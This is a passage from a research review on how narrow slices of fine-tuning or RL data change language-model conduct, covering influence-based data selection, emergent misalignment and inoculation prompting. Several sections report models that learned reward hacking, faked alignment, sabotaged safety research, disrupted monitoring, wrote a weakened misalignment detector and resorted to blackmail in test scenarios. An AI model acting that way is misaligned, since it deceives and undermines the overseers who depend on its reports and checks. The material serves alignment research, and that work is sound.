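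Some of the gain came from abstaining too often. In the unaltered OLMo 2 7B, 77 percent of abstentions were on unanswerable questions. This fell to 73 percent after random rewriting and 68 percent after rewriting the "discouraging" examples. The advantage over random rewriting was largest on the kinds of question the researchers had used to compute the scores, and it was inconsistent on questions that merely lacked context.

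Deletion and rewriting can rank examples differently because only rewriting adds the influence of a new response. Suppose the original response to prompt A has an influence of 1 on abstention and an abstaining response would have an influence of 8. For prompt B, the figures are 3 and 4. In a dataset of N examples, deleting A lowers the abstention measure by 1/N and deleting B lowers it by 3/N, so deletion ranks B first. Rewriting A raises the measure by 7/N and rewriting B raises it by only 1/N, so a developer who intends to rewrite would get a much larger change from A.

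One would expect B from a prompt whose response already abstains. Luo and colleagues found signs of this when they selected examples whose activations closely matched those of unanswerable questions. Rewriting these examples to discourage abstention worked about as well as rewriting the influence-selected ones. Rewriting them to encourage abstention worked much less well, probably because many of the original responses already abstained.

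Influence scores estimate the effect of deletion, but they also seem to find prompts strongly connected to the behaviour, whether the current responses encourage or discourage it. On OLMo 2 1B, rewriting the examples chosen by influence scores had larger and more lasting effects than rewriting those chosen by gradient similarity, probes or training loss. Ignoring the sign of the influence also worked well. The ranking computed on this small model generally beat random selection when used to choose examples for the other three models, so a developer might save compute by scoring the data with a smaller model.

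The contrast was similar for refusing harmful requests. On HarmBench, a test where higher scores are safer, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.84. Rewriting the responses in the top-ranked examples to be compliant lowered this to 0.42, compared with 0.63 for random examples. Deleting the same top-ranked examples left it at 0.83. Rewriting responses towards refusal worsened the score on XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests, from 0.52 to 0.25.

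Luo and colleagues' deletion results alone would be misleading, because deleting the selected examples had no special effect but altering their feedback had a large one. It is unclear why deletion worked for Paulo and colleagues but not for Luo and colleagues. Much of the difference is probably due to what they removed. Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of a dataset in which every example taught the same kind of behaviour, while Luo and colleagues removed a fortieth of a varied one.

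### Correcting harmful examples instead of deleting them

Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared deletion and rewriting without relying on a ranking. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of harmless conversations, chose a random share of the bad examples, and either deleted them or had another model write correct answers to the same prompts. With no change to the data, 28.5 percent of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. The other rates, averaged over three seeds, were:

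| Share of bad examples altered | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

At 25 percent, or 1,712 examples, correction lowered the rate by 9 points and deletion by 1.7, so correction had about five times the effect per example. The experiment used only three seeds, and neither the small effect of deletion at 25 percent nor the difference between the two methods at 10 percent is distinguishable from chance. But correction also beat deletion by 5.1 points with Gemma 4 12B and by 14.9 points on bad financial advice.

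Rewording the bad advice while keeping its content gave a rate of 29.6 percent, so new wording alone doesn't seem to help. The correction may not have to be on the same prompt. When Epifano deleted the 1,712 bad examples and added correct answers to 1,712 new medical questions, the rate was 23.1 percent, between the results of deletion and correction. Adding model-written answers to questions about home repairs, bicycles, the outdoors and pets gave 21.8 percent. Much of the benefit therefore came from adding good data of almost any kind. A fair estimate of the effect of correcting particular examples has to subtract the effect of adding the same number of good answers to other questions.

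The same was true of repairing a model that was already misaligned. A short round of further training on corrected answers to the original prompts lowered the rate from 28.5 to 2.4 percent. Training on correct answers to other medical questions lowered it to 2.5 percent, and training on ordinary chat data lowered it to 14.9 percent. Epifano warns that a repaired model might still misbehave on prompts that resemble its original training data, which the test questions don't cover.

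Epifano chose the examples at random because an attempt to rank them had failed. Across ten groups of examples used to develop the method, the best ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of deletion and retraining, but across 20 new random groups the correlation was −0.05. This is a good reason to always test a ranking on fresh data, but it is weak evidence about influence functions in general. The random groups contained similar amounts of bad advice, so even the true labels had a correlation of only 0.04. The behaviour measure was also very narrow, since 67 of the 71 misaligned answers it was based on were to a single question about gender roles.

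Rewriting examples was a more informative test. Correcting the 685 examples that the gradient method ranked highest gave a misalignment rate of 25.1 percent, no better than the 24.8 percent from correcting 685 random bad examples. Correcting the 685 that a language-model judge rated most harmful gave 22.3 percent. The judge cost a few dollars, while the gradient methods took about 12 hours on a high-end GPU.

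### Spread-out causes and small, effective changes

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) describes a case where deletion and rewriting give almost completely different results. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's training data. When a later Gemini model wrote the answers, Flash picked up that model's tendencies to doubt that the year was really 2026 and to resort to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. With the original answers, which other models had written, these tendencies largely disappeared.

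The researchers then changed the data only for the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with the original ones removed the confusion about the year, even though all the other answers were still Gemini's. Dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with the 540 prompts that involved roleplay. They suggest that when examples of a trait are missing, the model can still learn it from related behaviour in the remaining answers. A replacement answer shows the model a different way to behave in those situations.

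They also mixed the two sets of answers at random. Confusion about the year rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, which fits a signal spread across the data. Blackmail needed fewer Gemini answers. Using them on 89 prompts, less than 1 percent of the data, was enough to increase it. Many different slices of the data could produce blackmail, so removing any one of them would prove little.

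Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, reproduced the blackmail result with public models. Training on a Gemma model's answers raised an Nvidia model's blackmail rate from about 5 percent to 25.8 percent. Deleting the roleplay prompts, which were 4.2 percent of the data, left the rate at 26.2 percent, while replacing the answers to those prompts with another model's reduced it to 8.7 percent. Rewriting doesn't always work better than deletion. Epifano points out that in Goodfire's experiment on OLMo 2, switching preference labels beat deletion only at the largest of the three sizes tested.

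Conmy also studied censorship, using a Qwen model that often denies documented facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. A small Llama model denied about 1 percent of these facts before training. Conmy trained it on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts, after removing the only four examples that a classifier flagged as sensitive in China. The Llama model then denied about 35 percent of the facts.

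There was almost nothing on the subject left to delete, but a small addition changed the behaviour a lot. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model lowered the rate to about 5 percent, while adding the same questions with Qwen's answers raised it to 48 percent. Conmy mentions follow-up work suggesting that more general political content could be responsible for the original behaviour, so its cause may be less diffuse than it looks.

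## Fine-tuning on a narrow slice and measuring conduct elsewhere

Conmy's experiment on censorship changed a model by adding 660 examples, when there was almost nothing relevant left to delete. Many researchers build the whole experiment around addition, usually in four steps:

1. Choose the slice and build a control slice that differs only in the suspected feature. If the slice contains wrong answers, the control could contain right answers to the same questions.
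2. Train copies of the same starting model on each slice, with several seeds.
3. Check that the models learned what the slices teach.
4. Compare the two groups of models on prompts far from both slices.

If only the models fine-tuned on the slice misbehave, the slice is enough to produce the behaviour from that starting point. It may not have caused the same behaviour in a model trained on a full mixture of data, because the rest of the mixture could cancel the slice's effect or produce the behaviour without it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. With subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the examples were bad. With insecure code, it appeared at three quarters. At 5 percent, neither slice produced any misalignment on the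 test questions, although training on either slice alone would have.

### Insecure code and bad advice

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment with this design in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security vulnerabilities and didn't disclose them. According to the journal's press notice, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original model. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice.

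Two controls narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) recounts that training on insecure code did not produce it either when the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, and the assistant was therefore doing what the user wanted. So insecure code alone is not enough to cause the spread. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about an assistant that would write it in reply to the user's request.

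Wang and colleagues extended the result to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions and three answers to each, one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong. Training on either kind of wrong answer caused broad misalignment for every subject, while training on the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, though this may be partly because models trained on the obviously wrong ones gave more absurd replies, which the grader counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

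The slices also produced different kinds of misconduct, which a single misalignment rate does not distinguish. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

In all these experiments the model imitated written answers, which could carry traces of the model that wrote them. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated four of the experiments with reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and misalignment appeared in many of the subject areas. A numerical reward contains much less information than a written answer, so most of the broader bad behaviour must have come from what the model had already learned.

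### Learning to cheat in flawed environments

Few developers would deliberately reward bad medical advice, but many accidentally reward cheating. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. For example, a model trained to write programs that pass tests may write one that exits before the tests run and so passes without solving the problem.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, then trained it with RL in programming environments that Anthropic had used in production. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad if you teach it to* reports that the model learned to cheat pervasively. It also reports that the model pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research, disrupted monitoring, cooperated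 with hackers, framed colleagues and reasoned about harmful goals, though the researchers had not trained it to do these other things.

In one test, the researchers asked the model to help write code for the study itself, and it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Ordinary RLHF afterwards only partly fixed the misalignment. The model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks, so a developer who measured conduct only in chat would have thought the problem was solved. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* notes that more varied safety training did work.

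OpenAI's results also depended on which behaviour was measured. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0 percent on their main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to reproduce, on a small scale, the spread from cheating to other conduct. They made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect, so honest solutions would fail, and the system prompt described the available hacks. Each run lasted only 24 updates of four problems each, and they ran every condition four or five times. The control was the same environment without the loopholes.

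Misalignment rose when a model began to cheat, but did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. The overall misalignment score averaged ten measures, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or invent evidence against a colleague. One pass through about a hundred problems was enough to change these measures. But the model received more feedback than the number of problems suggests, because it sampled several answers to each problem and each answer had its own reward.

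### The same reward with a different prompt

MacDiarmid and colleagues then kept the environments and rewards the same and changed only the system prompt's instructions about cheating. The Decoder reports that strict warnings against reward hacking led to much more misalignment. With permission or encouragement to hack, there was much less, and the models still learned to cheat but their cheating no longer spread to deception and sabotage. Anthropic says it now trains Claude this way as a safeguard against unnoticed hacks.

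The technique is called inoculation prompting. Anthropic describes it as explicitly requesting the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then omitting the request when the model is in use. It resembles the educational control for insecure code, since both change what a response means without changing its text.

Two papers from October 2025, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, offer compatible explanations. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that a model told to misbehave has less to learn from an example of misbehaviour, so training puts less pressure on its general character. The instruction has to fit the behaviour, because prompts with an unrelated meaning don't work. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turn a similar idea into a rough formula, which amounts to

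change in the behaviour without the instruction ≈ k × (level the feedback rewards − level the instruction already produces)

Here k is the fraction of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose a model cheats on 5 percent of tasks normally and on 90 percent when told that cheating is fine, and the feedback rewards cheating every time. Ordinary training raises the normal rate by 95 points. Training with the instruction can raise the instructed rate by only 10 points, so even if all of that carries over (k = 1), the normal rate ends at 15 percent. The difference in brackets plays the same role as the gap term in Ren's analysis of gradient updates. Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that elicited the behaviour most strongly before training also suppressed it best afterwards, so a developer can compare candidate instructions without training a model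 on each.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports an especially clean result for RL. Two Qwen models cheated nearly 100 percent of the time when the training prompt included a sentence hinting at the loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed it. Restoring the sentence brought the cheating back. Tan and colleagues likewise suspect that inoculated models learn to show the trait only after a contextual trigger.

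Inoculation has failed in several experiments. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, Jose (2026) fine-tuned models on more realistic examples of reward hacking and found that only prompts close to the one used to generate the examples prevented misalignment from spreading. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) used one general instruction that told the model it was an evil assistant. This prevented broad misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model but worked less well in a 7-billion-parameter model, and adding an evil trait during RL could stop a model from learning its task at all. Jose and Stastny found that inoculated models that cheated scored about the same as models that never cheated, but an earlier replication with other open models found no measurable benefit.

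Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission before RL began. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. After RL, models trained this way scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that cheated without having been trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association between cheating and misbehaviour instead of breaking it. The model's stated opinion of reward hacking was therefore a poor predictor of how practising it would affect the model's conduct.

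Earlier training can steer the effect of a slice when there is no strong association to overcome. Another set of documents described models that hack rewards as preferring consequentialist ethics, and after RL the cheating models did reason that way more often. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which two small Llama models were trained on the same statements of cheese preferences. One had first been trained on documents that explained those preferences by affordability, and it came to prefer cheaper things in art and transport. The other had first been trained on documents that attributed them to American values, and it became more pro-American in its political opinions. The effect of the cheese data on political opinions therefore depended on both the data and the starting model.

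### Small slices that improve conduct

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for slices that spread good conduct. Anthropic had found that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could serve its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Averaged over these three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time. The researchers fine-tuned it on several datasets:

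| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first dataset worked surprisingly badly, even though it was the obvious remedy. It contained about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant always declined to misbehave in situations very similar to the tests. For the second dataset, Kutasov and colleagues added a system prompt encouraging careful ethical thought while the model wrote its responses, then removed the prompt before training. The actions were the same, but the responses explained the values behind them. The results were similar when they cut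 all the datasets to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain the improvement.

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, without using tools or acting on its own. Yet 3 million tokens of this data had as much effect as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The advice data produced a reduction of 7 points per million tokens, 28 times the 0.25 points from the test-like data. Diminishing returns explain part of the gap, since the first 29 million tokens of the test-like data had already produced most of its effect.

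The advice data also did better than either size of the test-like set on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour, which is the more important comparison for general conduct. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios and got its blackmail rate close to zero, but that model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on scenarios close to the test can lower the measured rate much more than it changes conduct elsewhere.

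Most of the advice data's effect depended on one step in how the researchers made it. After drafting a response, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes Claude's intended character, and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, training lowered the misalignment rate only slightly, to 19 percent. When the researchers instead left out a step that improved the users' questions, the rate was 2 percent, within the margin of error. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching reasons works better than demonstrating actions alone. The ablation supports that, but rewriting could have improved the responses in other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate those improvements from the effect of the reasoning.

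The researchers also tried putting a system prompt describing a ruthless assistant before well-behaved responses. They report that this reduced misalignment more, because the prompt pushed the model towards bad behaviour and the response had to overcome it. This reverses inoculation by widening the gap between what the model would do and what it is trained to do, so each example changes the model more.

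In a last experiment, the researchers changed the RL environments. Most of Anthropic's harmlessness training consisted of chats in which a user made a harmful request. The researchers kept the users' messages but added definitions of tools the model could call and longer, more varied system prompts. Although the tools were never useful for the task, the model improved faster on the tests, which do involve tools. The researchers call the effect substantial in the post's introduction, but small though significant in its results section. Because they added the tools and the new system prompts together, the experiment can't show how much the tools contributed.

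### One mathematics problem

In the most extreme example of a small slice, Yiping Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning in 2025 to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, repeatedly on a single math problem, rewarding correct final answers. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Training on a set of about 1,200 problems that included this one gave the same score.

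This is a very large effect for a single problem. But many other single problems also produced large gains, so this one's advantage over a randomly chosen problem would be much smaller. The model also wrote many different answers to the problem during training and received a reward for each.

Much of the gain had little to do with mathematics. When the researchers separated out the effect of learning to present answers in the expected format, in a later version of the paper, only 8.6 of the 37.6 points remained. Rulin Shao and colleagues, also in 2025, trained the 7-billion-parameter version with random rewards, and its MATH500 accuracy still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. These Qwen models often work through problems by writing code in their answers, and training made this habit more frequent even when the rewards were random. Random rewards did little for Llama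 and OLMo models, which lacked this useful habit.

These results suggest that most of the gain came from eliciting what the model could already do rather than teaching it something new, as Rosser and Lee proposed for assistant habits. The test is also flawed. Another group found in 2025 that Qwen2.5 could often complete MATH500 problems from their opening words, presumably because it had seen them in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. A slice can therefore greatly change measured performance by bringing out something the model already does, in which case the size of the change reflects the model more than the slice.

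### Why a narrow lesson becomes a broad one

In the leading explanation for emergent misalignment, fine-tuning also elicits something the model has already learned. During pretraining, a model reads text by and about many kinds of people and learns to imitate them. If fine-tuning then rewards bad medical advice, the model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could shift towards a character who gives bad advice in general. Both fit the training data, but the second also brings in that character's other habits.

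A small calculation shows why the general change can be easier to learn. Suppose a model's tendency to give a bad answer is the dot product of two weights with two features. The first feature equals 2 on every prompt. The second equals 1 on medical prompts and 0 elsewhere. Both weights start at zero, and training has to raise the tendency by 2 on medical prompts. The solution that affects only medical prompts is (0, 2), which has length 2. The shortest solution is (0.8, 0.4), which has length 0.89, and gradient descent finds it because every update points along (2, 1). This solution also raises the tendency by 1.6 on non-medical prompts, which is 80 percent of the change on medical prompts.

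In a 2026 paper, Anna Soligo and colleagues found something similar in real models. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, general misalignment takes smaller parameter changes than narrow misalignment and is more stable. A penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions suppressed the broad misalignment, but the misalignment returned after very little training without the penalty.

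In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried another way to find a narrow solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a solution with equally low training loss but better general conduct. None of the schedules produced a meaningful improvement. This fits the idea that ordinary training readily finds the general solution, but the evidence is modest because the runs might all have reached similar solutions.

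Wang and colleagues looked for the new character inside GPT-4o. They measured which of a sparse autoencoder's 2.1 million features became more active after training on bad data, and selected 1,000 candidates. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest usually responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

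More direct evidence came from the reasoning models. After RL that rewarded bad answers, some of them mentioned alternative characters in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona". Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. They take this as a sign that the model had partly left the character its safety training had shaped.

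The main rival explanation is forgetting, in which further training of almost any kind wears away a model's safety training and exposes its earlier behaviour. Giordani favours a similar account, and Kaczér and colleagues note in its support that harmless data can also cause some misalignment. But Wang and colleagues got similar levels of misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Zhang and colleagues compared the harmlessness scores of misaligned models and their pretrained versions question by question, and found an average correlation of about 0.3 on two larger sets of questions. Forgetting may therefore explain part of the pattern, but the fine-tuned models had not simply returned to their pretrained behaviour.

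The persona explanation also suggests a way to choose good data. Kaczér and colleagues looked for ordinary examples that a misaligned model would find much less likely than an aligned one, and mixed them into the bad data. They scored each example by

(misaligned models' average loss − aligned model's loss) / (aligned model's loss + a small constant)

Examples chosen this way, with refusals filtered out, gave the best overall results of the methods compared. Randomly chosen examples prevented less misalignment and made the model's answers less coherent.

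### How robust is emergent misalignment?

Two papers from the summer of 2026 questioned the evidence. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first phase produced emergent misalignment. Forty safe examples then seemed to remove it for good, since the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, much of the effect disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

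The finding weakens claims that models recover easily from misalignment. Wang and colleagues had reported that 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1 percent, and differences in length or style might also explain part of that drop. Rao and colleagues also found no consistent link between misalignment and the sudden internal transitions that earlier researchers had described. But they did reproduce the original effect, in which narrow training changes a model's conduct elsewhere.

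Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored the same model answers with different judges and slightly different rules, such as whether a score exactly on the threshold counts as misaligned. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the difference between Betley and colleagues' 20 percent and Paulo and colleagues' 45 percent might mean very little. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, because the same judge scores the slice and its control. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that checks its judges against human labels for each type of behaviour. The benchmark also includes three test formats that need no judge, because they compare the probabilities a model assigns to a good and a bad response.

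Gupta and colleagues' other objection, that data may cause misalignment just by being unusual, is more serious for anyone estimating leverage. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two strange but innocuous datasets, one about unpopular aesthetic tastes and one about excrement, and found that 5.88 and 4.52 percent of coherent answers were misaligned. A slice that produces a rate of 5 percent might therefore do so only because it is unusual. Rates of 20 percent or more are harder to explain this way, especially when training on correct answers to the same questions produces no misalignment. The background rate for odd data probably varies between models, though.

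Many of the early studies also used about 50 test questions or fewer, and nearly all their training data came from language models. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 1,414 everyday questions and trained them on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. One training set used the most upvoted answer to each question, and the other used the most downvoted. Both sets caused broad misalignment, so the effect doesn't depend on text written by a model. The downvoted answers caused more, but testing only that set would have made bad chemistry seem responsible for all of the misalignment.

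## Predicting a slice's side effects before training

Zhang and colleagues measured how human-written chemistry answers affect a model by training it on them and then testing it. A developer choosing between slices would rather forecast the effects from only the data and the untrained model. A forecast can take less compute than a training run, and it lets the developer drop a bad slice before any model learns from it.

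### Why forecasting is harder than tracing a known fault

Tracing starts from a behaviour that somebody has already noticed, but a forecaster has to work out which of many possible behaviours will change, and in which direction, when most may barely change.

The forecaster also has to weigh examples that push in opposite directions. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) describe how OLMo 3 7B began to validate users' psychotic beliefs after DPO. They ranked the preference pairs using Xiao and Aranguri's activation method. In the top-ranked pair, the preferred response complied and the other refused, which fits the new behaviour. But in the bottom-ranked pair, the preferred response refused, and the ranking can't explain why pairs like that one failed to prevent the change.

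Suppose 400 pairs each push a model towards compliance by 1 unit, and 600 pairs each push it away by 0.5. The net push is 100 units towards compliance. If the 600 pairs each pushed by 0.8 instead, the net push would be 80 units away from compliance, but the same 400 pairs would still top the ranking. Sun, Conmy and Engels therefore treat prediction as a better test than ranking of whether researchers understand what a dataset teaches.

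### How training on one value changes the others

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of training on one value at a time. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as being honest and considerate towards third parties, and trained four base models from the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 families. For DPO, they collected 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values and left out the other 17 because public data contained too few pairs for them. For SFT, they generated prompts and value-supporting responses for all 66.

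They then tested every model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. A language model judged how far each response followed a given value, and averaging these judgements gave a score between 0 and 1. Let a be the base model's score on value v₂, and a′ its score after training on value v₁. The generalization score is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a, and (a′ − a) / a if it is lower

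If training on v₁ raises the score on v₂ from 0.6 to 0.8, then G = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so training has closed half of the gap to a perfect score of 1. If the score falls from 0.6 to 0.45, then G = −0.15/0.6 = −0.25. A G of −1 means the trained model never follows v₂. Calculating G for every pair gives a matrix with one row for each value trained on and one column for each value tested.

To predict this matrix without training on each value, Liu and colleagues represented every value as a vector and used the cosine similarity between two vectors as the prediction. The best vectors came from the model's activations on responses that support or oppose a value, as in persona vectors. Predictions from these vectors had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the real matrix, which is modest, since it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. Vectors made from written descriptions of the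 values reached only 0.05, so the wording of a value is almost no help in predicting its side effects.

Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because cosine similarity gives the same forecast for the effect of A on B as for the effect of B on A. Liu and colleagues estimate that this limits any such method to a correlation of about 0.89. The true effects may still be quite lopsided. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built a similar matrix for 67 behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, using steering instead of training, and found that side effects were often asymmetric.

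Activations also helped predict how well several values work together. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a message that violated the set into the model's side of the conversation and checked whether the model returned to its trained values. Models trained on sets with more similar activation vectors were more likely to recover, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the written descriptions had no significant relationship with recovery.

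### Using row totals to find high-leverage values

A value with high leverage would have large entries across its row of the matrix. Liu and colleagues use the matrix to test forecasts, not to rank values, but a developer could rank them by adding up each row, leaving out the entry for the trained value itself.

When a slice's side effects are added up, increases and decreases cancel unless their signs are ignored. Suppose training on value A changes four other values by 0.4, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.2, while training on value B changes each of them by 0.1. The signed totals are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, so B appears to have the larger effect. Ignoring the signs gives 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. With 4,000 preference pairs behind each value, that is 0.0003 per pair for A and 0.0001 for B, so each of A's pairs changes the model's values three times as much overall. A developer who only cares whether the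 changes are good or bad would keep the signs and weight each change by the importance of the value affected.

Absolute totals also include noise, because random increases and decreases no longer cancel. If chance moved each score by 0.05 on average, a value with no side effects would still have a total of 3.25 across 65 other values. Training on 4,000 random pairs would give a baseline to subtract. The score can also exaggerate small changes. A rise from 0.95 to 0.97 closes 40 percent of the remaining gap, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

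Overlapping columns are a more awkward problem. If ten of the tested values all reward caution, a slice that makes the model refuse more often will appear to have changed ten things. Sun, Conmy and Engels ran into this with OLMo 3.

### OLMo 3's values at each stage of training

One study tested OLMo 3 7B after pretraining and after each of four later stages: SFT on reasoning data, SFT on instructions, DPO and RL. The test used 43,960 queries, each of which implicitly forced a choice between two of 265 values. A judge rated how strongly each answer favoured either value, and a Bradley-Terry model converted the ratings into a score for each value.

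Instruction SFT and DPO changed the values most, and RL least. The researchers suggest RL had little effect because its rewards only checked whether answers were correct. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO, which agrees with the fault Xiao and Aranguri found in OLMo 2.

Many of these changes turned out to reflect a single change in how often the model refused. For values such as respect for intellectual property, the test's most favourable answer was usually a refusal, so a model that refuses more gains on all such values at once. Sun, Conmy and Engels wrote a new version of the test with less risky queries and no refusals among its reference answers. This weakened the link between these values, but safety-related values still tended to rise and fall together.

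To predict the changes, they represented each training example by its activation difference, its gradient or a text embedding (a vector from a separate model that represents the text's meaning). They averaged these representations over the dataset, measured how far the average pointed along each value's vector, and ranked the values by the result. They predicted only the ranking because a value's vector can contain a generic part that almost any dataset would match.

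Across several models and datasets, most correlations between predicted and actual changes were positive, but the researchers call the results somewhat inconclusive. Activations worked better for DPO and text embeddings for SFT. On a dataset of buggy code, the embeddings failed to predict the loss of safety-related values, presumably because the text was only about programming, while activations predicted it moderately well.

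The method compares chosen responses only with rejected ones, so it doesn't account for how the chosen responses differ from the model's current behaviour. In one preference dataset about harmlessness, the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that training would make OLMo safer. OLMo instead became less safe, because even the chosen responses were much less safe than the answers it already gave.

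### Would a small sample be enough?

Sun, Conmy and Engels got similar and stable predictions from 1 percent of each dataset. They take this to suggest that the signal for a value is spread through the data, in which case no small group of examples would affect it much. The result makes it unlikely that a few extreme examples dominate the average. But it concerns only the forecasts, which are averages by design and were only partly right. Rare examples could still affect the trained model in ways an average doesn't capture.

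Selecting a large part of the data did make a difference. Training OLMo on only the safer half of WildChat, a dataset of real conversations, made it safer than training it on the whole dataset. The other half had limited the improvement, so removing it had more effect than its small share of a list of top causes would suggest.

The starting model also mattered. The researchers ran DPO on 16,000 pairs, then repeated it with every preference reversed. The two responses in each pair differed by the same amount in both runs, but the reversed labels, which favoured refusal, changed the model's values more. OLMo was apparently easier to push further towards safety than away from it. A forecast based only on the data would give the two runs equal and opposite effects.

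### Looking for concepts in preference data

Averages can hide behaviour that appears only on certain kinds of prompt. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a study from Goodfire, looked for concepts that distinguish chosen from rejected responses in particular parts of a dataset. They used Dolci, the data behind OLMo 3's post-training, and a Llama 3.1 8B model that they had already fine-tuned on its demonstrations. The method works in four steps:

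1. Use a sparse autoencoder to break each response's activations into features, and group features that tend to occur together into concepts.
2. Group preference pairs whose responses involve similar concepts, ignoring which response was chosen.
3. For each group, calculate how much more often a concept appears in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.
4. Subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset.

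The subtraction matters because chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset, which would make many concepts look preferred.

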